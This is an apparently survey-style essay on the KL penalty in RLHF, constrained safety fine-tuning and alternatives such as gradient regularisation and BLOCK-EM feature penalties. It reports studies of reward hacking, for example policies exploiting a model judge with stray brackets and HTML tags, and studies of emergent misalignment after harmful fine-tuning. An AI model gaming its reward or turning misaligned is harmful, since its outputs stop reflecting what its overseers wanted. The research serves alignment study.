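# Replacing the KL Penalty in Preference Fine-Tuning with a Safety Barrier

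## How preference fine-tuning ties a model to its reference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. It follows two earlier stages. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a model that can continue any passage, and supervised fine-tuning on example answers turns it into one that responds to requests. RLHF then shifts that model towards the answers people prefer. Most versions also keep the model close to a fixed copy of its starting point, the reference model, by penalising the difference between the two, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this KL penalty as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026.

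The KL penalty discourages change in general, but a developer often wants something more specific, such as a guarantee that the model gives harmful answers no more than one time in a thousand. A standard way to enforce such a limit in mathematical optimisation is a barrier, a term that grows without bound as the solution nears the limit. Whether a barrier could replace the KL penalty depends first on what the penalty does.

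### From preference pairs to a policy

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* set the pattern in 2019, and later work largely follows it. People see a prompt x and two responses, and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to assign each response a score r(x, y) that accounts for these choices. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

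P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Only differences in score matter, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt changes nothing.

In the last stage the developer trains the language model itself. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy π, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, training seeks the policy that maximises

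E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

summed over responses and averaged over prompts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets the price of each nat. In practice nobody can sum over all possible responses, so the training program samples some from the current policy and subtracts β(log π − log π_ref) from the reward of each.

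Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near text resembling the reward model's training data, the only text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the policy's responses. Korbak and Perez (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising reward alone turns the model into a degenerate distribution, since the best strategy is to produce the top-scoring response every time.

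### The closed form

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert derives it by rearrangement. Writing π_β for this policy, the objective for one prompt equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π_β). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π_β.

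In words, the solution takes the reference and reweights each response by an exponential of its reward. For Korbak and Perez this is Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The ratio between two responses is often the easiest way to read the formula:

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that a smaller β leads to more reward hacking, because it magnifies every difference in reward, including those caused by the reward model's mistakes.

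The closed form assumes that the network can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared two common training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, with the best reward attainable at each KL divergence. Both fell well short on a summarisation task and a safety task.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, uses the closed form to avoid reinforcement learning. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the intractable Z cancels. This gives the probability of a human choice in terms of the policy, and a developer can fit the policy directly to the preference pairs, as in ordinary classification. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that DPO and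 RLHF give the same policy in their idealised setting, while *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the match rests on an implicit assumption. Either way, DPO requires that the solution under the KL term can be inverted to recover the reward, and any term that replaced it would have to allow the same step.

### A limit on KL and a penalty on KL

Instead of pricing KL, a developer could cap it: maximise the expected reward among all policies with KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ τ. The two formulations trace out the same solutions. Gölz and colleagues state this result for RLHF and write out the proof for a related method that treats preference training as a game. For RLHF, one direction takes a few lines. Let π_β maximise the penalised objective, and set τ to its KL divergence from the reference. Any other policy π within that cap satisfies

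E_π[r] ≤ E_πβ[r] − β(τ − KL(π‖π_ref)) ≤ E_πβ[r],

because π cannot beat π_β on the penalised objective and its KL is no larger than τ. So π_β is also the best policy under the cap. The converse uses duality. Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, KL is convex, and the reference itself sits strictly inside any positive cap. Under those conditions there is always a price on KL, a Lagrange multiplier, at which the capped solution also solves the penalised problem. That price is β.

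If the cap is so loose that the policy can reach the highest reward without hitting it, the matching β is zero. At the opposite extreme, *What Is Lost in Post-Training* (2026), which adds a second KL limit to the usual objective, notes that generally no finite penalty enforces a tolerance of exactly zero. It also notes that the matching β depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference. A developer who sets one β for all prompts therefore allows different amounts of movement on different prompts.

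The equivalence also gives little information about the course of training. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tried a constant penalty per token but could not find a workable value. Smaller penalties became negligible once the policy found a strategy with high enough reward, while a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. They built a hard cap into the network instead. In theory, some β would have matched their cap, but they would have had to know that value in advance.

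### KL as a barrier

The KL penalty already acts like a barrier against responses the reference never gives. If the reference gives a response probability zero and the policy gives it any positive probability, the divergence is infinite, so any positive weight on the penalty rules that response out. Cohen and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer KL to other measures of distance. Under a cap on total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability, a policy can start doing things the reference never does.

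KL also acts at the other edge, where the policy's own probability for a response approaches zero. The divergence stays finite there, since p log p tends to zero with p, but its derivative with respect to π(y) contains log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which falls to minus infinity. However low a response's reward, giving it some small probability therefore always yields a better objective value than giving it none, so the closed form assigns a positive probability to everything the reference might produce.

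Neither property depends on whether a response is harmful. KL depends only on the two sets of probabilities, so it protects a harmful response from elimination exactly as it protects a good one. The infinite penalty also rarely applies to language models, because their output layer normally gives every token a probability above zero, which makes every response possible, however unlikely.

The KL penalty for favoring a response that is unlikely under the reference is modest. Suppose the reference gives a certain harmful answer one time in a million. A policy that always gives it has a divergence of log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats, the maximum for this answer. A policy that gives it half the time, and keeps the other responses in their old proportions, has a divergence of about 6.2 nats. The penalty for the full 13.8 nats is 6.9 units of reward at β = 0.5 and 0.69 at β = 0.05. Averaged over a 200-token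 response, 13.8 nats is only 0.07 nats per token, which looks negligible on a training chart, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total.

Another objection in their paper concerns the reference itself. Developers trust the people whose writing the model imitates, and the reference only approximates those people. Suppose they would never give a certain answer, but the reference, having learned from limited data, gives it one time in a thousand. A policy identical to the reference then has zero KL divergence from the reference but infinite KL divergence from the people. KL violates the triangle inequality, so keeping a policy close to the reference does not guarantee that it is close to the people.

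### Adding a limit on harm

To state a limit on harmful behaviour, the objective needs a second score. The cost c(x, y) measures how harmful a response is, and the threshold b is the largest expected cost the developer will accept. The constrained problem is then

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ b.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied this set-up to language models, with separate reward and cost models and a KL term to the reference. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how the cost model learns from people's judgments of which of two responses is less safe and whether each one is safe or unsafe. The margin h = b − E[c] is how far the policy's expected cost is below the limit b, so it is positive when the policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. The feasible set contains every policy that satisfies all the constraints.

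*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) starts with a limit on the cost of the model's outputs, then relaxes it to a limit on the expected, or average, cost, which is easier to optimise. If the cost is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the rate of harmful answers. Learned cost models usually give a wider range of scores, often negative for safe responses, so many very safe answers can offset some dangerous ones. The average over prompts can also be low even if the rate of harmful answers is high on a few of them.

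*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) shows, for an equivalent problem that sets a minimum safety score, that the objective is strictly concave in the policy's probabilities and the constraint is linear, so there is exactly one best policy. If at least one policy satisfies the constraint with a positive margin, duality also holds, and some penalty coefficient on cost gives the same optimum as the constraint. These results apply to optimizing over probabilities, but training adjusts the network's weights, and the problem is not concave in those.

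### A running example

One prompt with three possible responses can show how the methods differ. The safe and helpful response has reward 1, the unsafe one has reward 2 because it is more helpful to the person asking, and a refusal has reward 0. Only the unsafe response has a cost, which is 1, and the threshold is b = 0.10.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Cost | Probability after KL-penalised training (β = 0.5) |
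|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and helpful | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0.590 |
| Unsafe, more helpful | 0.05 | 2 | 1 | 0.363 |
| Refusal | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.047 |

The last column comes from the closed form. The three weights are 0.60 × e² ≈ 4.43, 0.05 × e⁴ ≈ 2.73 and 0.35 × e⁰ = 0.35, and dividing each by their sum, 7.51, gives the probabilities. The reference is feasible, with a margin of 0.05. The trained policy gives the unsafe response about 36% of the time, so its margin is −0.26. Its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.62 nats, so capping the divergence at 0.62 nats would have produced the same policy.

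A larger β can fix this, but it also limits the desired changes. Raising β to about 1.75 lowers the probability of the unsafe response to 0.10, but the policy still refuses 22% of the time, compared with 5% at β = 0.5, even though refusing less is not unsafe. The fix also depends on the reward. If the unsafe response scored 3 instead of 2, β = 1.75 would no longer keep its probability within the threshold.

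### A fixed anchor and a limit on each step

So far the reference has stayed fixed throughout training. RLHF programs also compare the policy with a slightly earlier version of itself. The most common training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), collects a batch of responses from the current policy and then makes several updates on that batch. For each token, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the probability at the time of sampling, and clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1. Clipping does not strictly prevent larger changes, but it removes the incentive to push the ratio further past the edge of the band, as *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) explains.

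Training usually includes both PPO's clipping and a KL penalty to the original model, and the term "trust region" is used for either one. A trust region is the set of policies close enough to the current one to be allowed as the next. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* uses the term for the clipping, whereas the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for the KL penalty in RLHF. The PPO objective in the same textbook chapter also contains the clipped ratio.

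Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, keep the two apart. Each of their updates carries two KL terms with separate weights, one for a reference that stays in place over many updates and one for the previous policy π_k:

π_{k+1} maximises E[A] − α KL(π‖π_ref) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_k),

where A measures how much better a response is than the alternative. Their setting is a game between two copies of the model, and they periodically reset the reference to the equilibrium that the updates have reached. The formula is also instructive for an ordinary fixed reward and a reference that never moves. In that case repeated updates converge to π ∝ π_ref exp(r/α). The step weight η has dropped out: it affects how fast the policy travels, and α alone decides where it stops.

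With α = 0 there is no stopping place short of the maximum reward. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, analyse training that resets the reference to the latest policy after every round. If each round finds its exact optimum, the policy after t rounds is proportional to π_ref exp(tηr). That is the closed form with β = 1/(tη), a penalty that fades as training goes on. In the running example, with η = 0.5, no single step moves the policy by more than 0.04 nats, yet the steps add up:

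| Steps | Step limit only: unsafe probability | Step limit only: KL from reference (nats) | Step limit and anchor (α = 0.5): unsafe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 2.06 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.996 | 2.96 | 0.35 |

The anchored run levels off at 0.36, the KL-only solution found above. Both runs cross the threshold of 0.10 at the second step.

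Developers still have reasons to loosen the anchor. A fixed anchor biases the result. *NashDreamer* (2026), which applies the same two-term update to games, notes that the method then settles some distance from the true equilibrium. Huang and colleagues find a less obvious problem. To come within ε of the best reward, the penalty to a fixed reference must be weak, of order ε. They construct a case in which plain policy-gradient training with any such penalty first makes the probability of the best response exponentially small, even as average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. The fixed penalty pulls back strongly only after that probability has collapsed. Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty at every step and avoids the collapse. This supports using step limits to aid optimisation, but it doesn't help a developer who wants the final model to resemble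 the original.

A redesign therefore has to specify which KL term it would replace. Reshaping the step limit around the constraint could keep each new policy inside the feasible set, but the policy could still drift arbitrarily far within that set, into text where the reward model is unreliable. Replacing the anchor, the KL penalty toward the reference, removes the only term that limits this drift, and a barrier on harmful answers has no effect on a policy that is harmless but incoherent.

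## What experiments show about the KL penalty

Developers expect the KL penalty to limit the damage from reward-model errors and to preserve what the reference model learned in earlier training, including how to write coherently and refuse harmful requests. Researchers have mostly tested these two effects separately, using rewards that a policy can exploit to test the first and harmful fine-tuning data to test the second.

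### Overoptimisation and the tails of reward error

The standard evidence on reward errors comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To avoid the expense of human judges, they used a "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality and trained smaller reward models on its labels. Optimising a policy against a small model raised the gold score at first, then lowered it once the policy's KL divergence from the reference grew large enough. This result links KL divergence to reward hacking, but it doesn't show that penalising the divergence is a good remedy. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues cite the same paper for the observation that the KL penalty slows training and may not improve the final policy.

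*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) derives conditions under which the KL penalty fails. It writes the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of a response and X is the reward model's error. Whether the penalty fails depends on how often the reference model produces responses with extreme scores. Let F̄(t) be the probability that a response from the reference model scores above t. The score distribution is heavy-tailed if F̄(t) shrinks more slowly than every exponential, so that e^(at) F̄(t) goes to infinity for every a > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

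If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, a small KL divergence guarantees nothing. For any reward target, however high, and any KL allowance, however small, some policy meets both. The proof constructs one. Take every response that scores above some high level t, and scale up their probabilities in proportion until they add up to c/t. Each of these responses scores more than t, so together they raise the average reward by roughly c or more. The KL cost is about

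(c/t) × log[(c/t) / F̄(t)],

which is at most (c/t) × (−log F̄(t)) when t is larger than c. For a heavy tail, −log F̄(t) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost goes to zero as t grows. For an exponential tail, −log F̄(t) equals t, the two t's cancel, and the cost stays near c. The table works this out for c = 10, with F̄(t) = 1/t³ as the heavy tail and e^(−t) as the light one. Every row raises the average reward by at least 10.

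| Level t | Probability of scoring above t after the shift | KL cost, heavy tail (nats) | KL cost, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If true quality V is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference has nearly the same true quality as the reference, even though its measured reward can be enormous. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A limit on the rate of harmful answers wouldn't prevent it either, because the policy has to produce the exploit with a probability of only c/t, which falls below any fixed threshold as t grows. This is true even if the cost model flags every such response.

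When the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, the optimal policy's average true quality grows without limit as β shrinks to zero, provided quality has no upper bound under the reference policy. The closed form for the optimal policy makes this plausible. It multiplies each reference probability by exp(U/β), where the modelled reward U is the sum of true quality V and error X, so this factor equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If V and X are independent and their tails are thin enough for the sums to converge, the two factors act separately, and true quality has the same distribution as it would under a perfect reward model. Part of the KL divergence comes from favouring responses with high error, but at a given β this does not reduce true quality.

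The heavy-tailed theorem proves that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence both grow under a fixed penalty, possibly along with true quality. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on KL, because once the measured reward is large, a policy at the cap gains more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good. A bounded reward removes the problem, but it can distort a task whose real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, clipping can give a stock-trading agent the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

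Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama chat model. The Pythia scores on random text and the Starling scores on generated text were both roughly normally distributed, while Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also ran an adversarial search for high-scoring sequences. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary output, but the chat model would almost never produce it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model. These reward models therefore appear light-tailed, although a stronger search might find exceptions.

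Light tails and independence together rule out the overoptimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence fails, and that responses the reward model overrates also tend to be bad. Even an error that averages zero at every level of quality can undo the gains from optimisation. In their counterexample, quality V follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is exactly zero otherwise. Very high scores then come mostly from mediocre responses with huge errors. As t rises, the average quality of responses scoring above t returns to zero, its value before any selection. For reward models of this kind, the KL penalty limits how much selection takes place but does not make the selection any better.

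### Making the reward harder to exploit

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, made the reward model cautious instead of the policy's objective. After ordinary reward training, they drew up to 64 responses to each prompt from a base policy and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. They then trained the reward model to lower that response's score relative to a response from the reference. The model still had to predict the human choices in the preference data, so a response kept a high score only if that data supported it.

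Tests of the result used PPO on summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), with Pythia-1B for the policy and reward models and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge. The percentages are win rates against human-written summaries.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | KL from reference (nats) | Without KL penalty | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
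| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Removing the KL penalty made results much worse with an ordinary reward model but improved them with the pessimistic one. The best policy was 114 nats from the reference, so a large divergence doesn't by itself mean low quality. The results are weaker evidence against using KL, though, because the new method's 40.8% is barely above the 40.2% achieved by the ordinary reward model with the KL penalty. χPO, which uses a chi-squared divergence, reached 39.2%. The gap was wider on a second task, continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, where the new method scored 98.3 and PPO with KL scored 91.8.

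The theory of Xu and colleagues also doesn't extend to the PPO policy in their experiment. Their guarantee applies to policies that pick the best of n samples, and it requires the preference data to cover that policy. Picking the best of 64 samples moves a policy at most log 64 − 63/64 ≈ 3.2 nats from the model it samples from. The PPO policy moved about 35 times further, and only the test results support it at that distance.

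Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward model alone and change how the policy moves. They start from the observation that true quality should vary smoothly, so that two similar responses deserve similar scores. If the reward model gives them very different ones, at least one score is wrong. They make this precise for pairs of responses within a distance δ of each other. Suppose the true rewards of such a pair can differ by at most Lδ, and the learned rewards differ by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ. If the policy produces such pairs with probability P, the reward model's prediction loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least

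2 × (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × P.

A policy at a sharp peak of the reward tends to be in a region where the reward model is inaccurate. Ackermann and colleagues use gradient regularisation to steer away from sharp peaks, penalising the squared length of the policy's gradient. The program computes the gradient twice, once at the current weights and once after a small trial step, and uses the difference to correct the update. In one of their setups, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

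They also argue that periodically resetting the reference to the current policy has a similar effect. On TL;DR, with a gold reward model as judge, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model reached a win rate of 62.2% when trained with an ordinary KL penalty and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each response against others to the same prompt. Adding resets raised this to 78.1%, above the 68.5% of a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained without them. Three of the four models they tried improved substantially, and the fourth fell from 82.5% to 82.0%. The gradient spiked after each reset. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank, along with the sharpness of the solution and the reward model's prediction loss.

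The direct comparison covers several kinds of reward. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the reward model learned from the preferences of GPT-4.1-nano, which also served as the judge. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the policy trained against either a program that checks the final answer or a small language model acting as judge.

| Task, reward and policy size | No regularisation | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularisation |
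|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, answer checker, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | – | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, answer checker, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | – | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | – | 41.0% |
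| GSM8K, model as judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |

The KL penalty was useful where the reward was easiest to exploit. Without regularisation, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to get high scores from the judge, but its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In a similar run, the smaller model's answers filled up with stray brackets and invented HTML tags. When the reward came from an answer checker, there was little to exploit, and the penalty only limited the policy's improvement.

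Gradient regularisation performed best in every row of the table, but the largest policy there has 3 billion parameters. The theory also assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which text doesn't have. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a reward model could have a broad, flat region of wrong scores. Their method would then steer the policy towards that region.

### Dropping the anchor for reasoning tasks

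The KL penalty has become less common in training for mathematics and code because answer checkers can score the outputs. A checker's score of 0 or 1 is bounded, so the heavy-tailed exploit can't occur, and the checker stays accurate however far the policy moves. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among recent models trained without the KL penalty, and Kimi K2 among those trained with it.

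Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, trained 3- and 4-billion-parameter models on mathematics with β = 0, using task reward alone. Accuracy improved and stayed up, and the final Qwen2.5-3B model scored 66.9% on MATH-500, level with its best checkpoint. When they varied β, lower values gave better and more stable accuracy. The reference in that comparison was a sharpened version of the original model, which gives even more probability to outputs the original already favoured. Training towards a sharpened distribution was itself unstable: when the same Qwen model was trained to produce the original's most likely outputs, it reached 63.5% and then collapsed to 19.6%. Some of the benefit of a low β may therefore come from being held less closely to a bad reference, so the experiment is weaker evidence about an ordinary one.

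In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping the penalty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They think removing the penalty suits a raw pretrained model, which has to change a great deal before it can reason at length, but they started from a model that already reasoned coherently. Without a penalty, its entropy collapsed early. Its responses became nearly identical, and GRPO learns only from differences between responses. A small KL penalty slowed the collapse, as did a looser upper clipping limit and an adaptive entropy bonus. The final recipe combined the KL penalty with the looser clipping.

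The researchers kept a very small KL penalty, with a β of 0.0001. At that setting, a divergence of 1,000 nats subtracts 0.1, while a correct answer adds 1, though the comparison is rough because GRPO rescales rewards. They also reset the reference model and the optimiser's internal state whenever progress stalled or validation scores dropped. When they continued the first stage of training without a reset, the model's score on a programming benchmark fell sharply. The finished model improved on its starting point by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles, but they did no equally long run without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

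A reference that keeps moving acts more like the step limit described earlier than like an anchor. Researchers disagree about why resetting the reference helps. *Scaling Up RL* offers the explanation that the KL term grows until it dominates the reward, and a reset brings it back to zero. As noted earlier, exact training with resets is equivalent to using a fixed reference with a smaller β, so if this explanation were complete, a weaker penalty should work equally well. Ackermann and colleagues tried both a lower β from the start and a β that drops when the reward stagnates, but neither worked as well as resets. The benefit seems to come from the path training takes, which the equivalence between exact solutions does not account for.

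### How the estimate changes the penalty

A training program has to estimate KL from sampled responses. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) found that the details of this estimate can determine whether training works. Let r = π_ref/π for a sampled token. The simplest estimator, K1, is −log r. A popular alternative, K3, is r − 1 − log r, which usually varies less. The program can subtract the estimate from the reward, treating it as a constant, or add it to the loss and differentiate through it. Both estimators give the right value of KL on average, but only one of the four combinations of estimator and placement gives the right gradient.

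| Estimator | Placement | Average effect on the policy | Result on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | The intended pull towards the reference | Stable, highest accuracy |
| K1 | Loss | None, only added noise | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 | Reward | The intended pull plus a push away from the reference | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 | Loss | The pull of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), token by token | Stable, lower accuracy |

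K1 in the loss has no average effect because the gradient of log π, averaged over the policy's own samples, is always zero. The collapse of K3 in the reward is easiest to understand for a response of a single token. There the gradient belongs to the objective

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(π_ref‖π).

Near the reference, the two divergences almost cancel, so they have little effect on the policy. Further away, the last term grows without limit as the policy's probability for a token that the reference uses approaches zero, so training increasingly rewards the policy for moving away.

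K3 in the loss is the usual choice in GRPO, and *Scaling Up RL* used it. It pulls the policy towards the reference through the reversed divergence, which also reverses where KL acts like a barrier. The penalty becomes infinite when the policy stops giving an answer that the reference sometimes gives, but stays finite when the policy starts giving one that the reference never gives. This is the wrong way round for a developer worried about harm, because the penalty discourages the policy from dropping the reference's occasional harmful answers and offers less resistance to new ones.

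Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset with β between 0.05 and 1. At β = 0.05 on Qwen, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on university-level physics, chemistry and biology questions not covered in training. On Llama, the gains from K1 in the reward were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. For both stable combinations, smaller values of β gave higher accuracy.

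KL helped more when the training data was out of date. Large training runs often save time by letting the policy learn from responses it produced several updates earlier. In tests of this arrangement with Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, training became unstable without KL, but the two stable combinations prevented this. Earlier conclusions about "the KL penalty" need some care because programs that use that name may push the policy in different ways.

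### Harmful fine-tuning data

The experiments above measure accuracy, while those on emergent misalignment test whether the anchor preserves safe behaviour. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on bad data in a narrow area makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including a suggestion of self-harm in reply to an everyday question.

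Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared ways for a company to prevent emergent misalignment while letting customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful examples, covering insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. A language model then judged the trained models' answers to general questions for misalignment and coherence. They applied the KL penalty during supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF, and computed it on the customer's training data.

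Among the other defences, persona vectors add an "evil" direction to the network's internal activity during training, so that the weights don't have to learn it. Interleaving mixes ordinary instruction data into the training data. A refined version, Interleaving++, selects examples that a misaligned model predicts much less accurately than an aligned one, and leaves out refusals. The first three columns below average the results over the four harmful datasets. The last column averages the results over the three altered versions of a synthetic arithmetic test, in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division swap meanings.

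| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Harmful answers within the narrow task | Altered arithmetic solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 34.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.3% |
| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 35.3% |
| Interleaving++ | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 35.7% |

The KL penalty cut broad misalignment by more than 90% on each dataset. It also produced the fewest incoherent answers of any defence, close to the untrained model's 1.1%. But it stopped the model from learning the altered arithmetic, a harmless task, and the model picked up only about half of the narrow behaviour in the customer's data. Kaczér and colleagues count the partial loss of narrow behaviour as a drawback, because a useful defence should leave the customer's narrow task intact.

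The arithmetic test shows the KL penalty's weakness. A model that has learned a new meaning for the plus sign must give answers to which the reference model assigns almost no probability, and KL penalizes them as much as equally improbable harmful answers. But the test is deliberately extreme. On a more realistic task, answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 44.6% with KL and 41.6% without it. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B did only slightly worse with KL, scoring 87.7% instead of 90.7%. How much KL reduces performance on ordinary customer tasks is still an open question.

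The alternatives to the KL penalty also had failures. In the same reinforcement learning test, persona vectors kept accuracy at its starting level of about 66%, or reduced it to 38% at a higher strength. Interleaving++ allowed the model to learn every task, but the model gave about ten times as many incoherent answers as with the KL penalty. Most of the figures for the harmful datasets come from single training runs, so small differences between defences mean little. Kaczér and colleagues also cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which misalignment spread again after minimal further training without the penalty.

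### Penalties aimed at harmful change

The blocked arithmetic is a reason to try a more selective penalty. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built one from the network's internal features. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity of one layer into tens of thousands of features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They compared a normal model with a misaligned one to find the features that had changed most. They then tested whether strengthening each feature in the normal model caused misalignment, and whether reversing it in the misaligned model reduced misalignment. They kept twenty features.

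During fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text. For a feature k that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

λ × max(0, z_k − z_k,original)²,

where z_k is the feature's strength. Features that fall with misalignment get the mirror image. The policy may move in the safe direction, or change any other feature, without paying anything. Unlike KL, this term depends on the direction of the change. It's a penalty rather than a barrier all the same, because it begins only after the policy has crossed the original value and stays finite at every finite distance beyond it.

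On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on bad financial advice raised misaligned answers on held-out prompts from 0% to 40%. A moderate penalty reduced the rate to 21%, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8% but left 12% of answers incoherent. Penalising the same twenty features also reduced misalignment from other kinds of bad data. Averaged over six domains, one setting of λ reduced misalignment by 93%, added 2.7 percentage points of incoherent answers, and lowered performance on the narrow task by 4% in relative terms. Across the range of strengths tested, this was a better trade-off than the KL penalty achieved. Penalising random features had little or no effect, so the choice of features mattered.

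When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more than one pass through the data, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. They froze the later layers to test whether those layers had learned to work around the constraint, but misalignment still returned. Restoring the original model's activity at the penalised layer did remove the misaligned behaviour, so the harmful signal was passing through that layer in features they hadn't penalised. A new search found some of these features, and penalising them along with the original ones kept misalignment lower.

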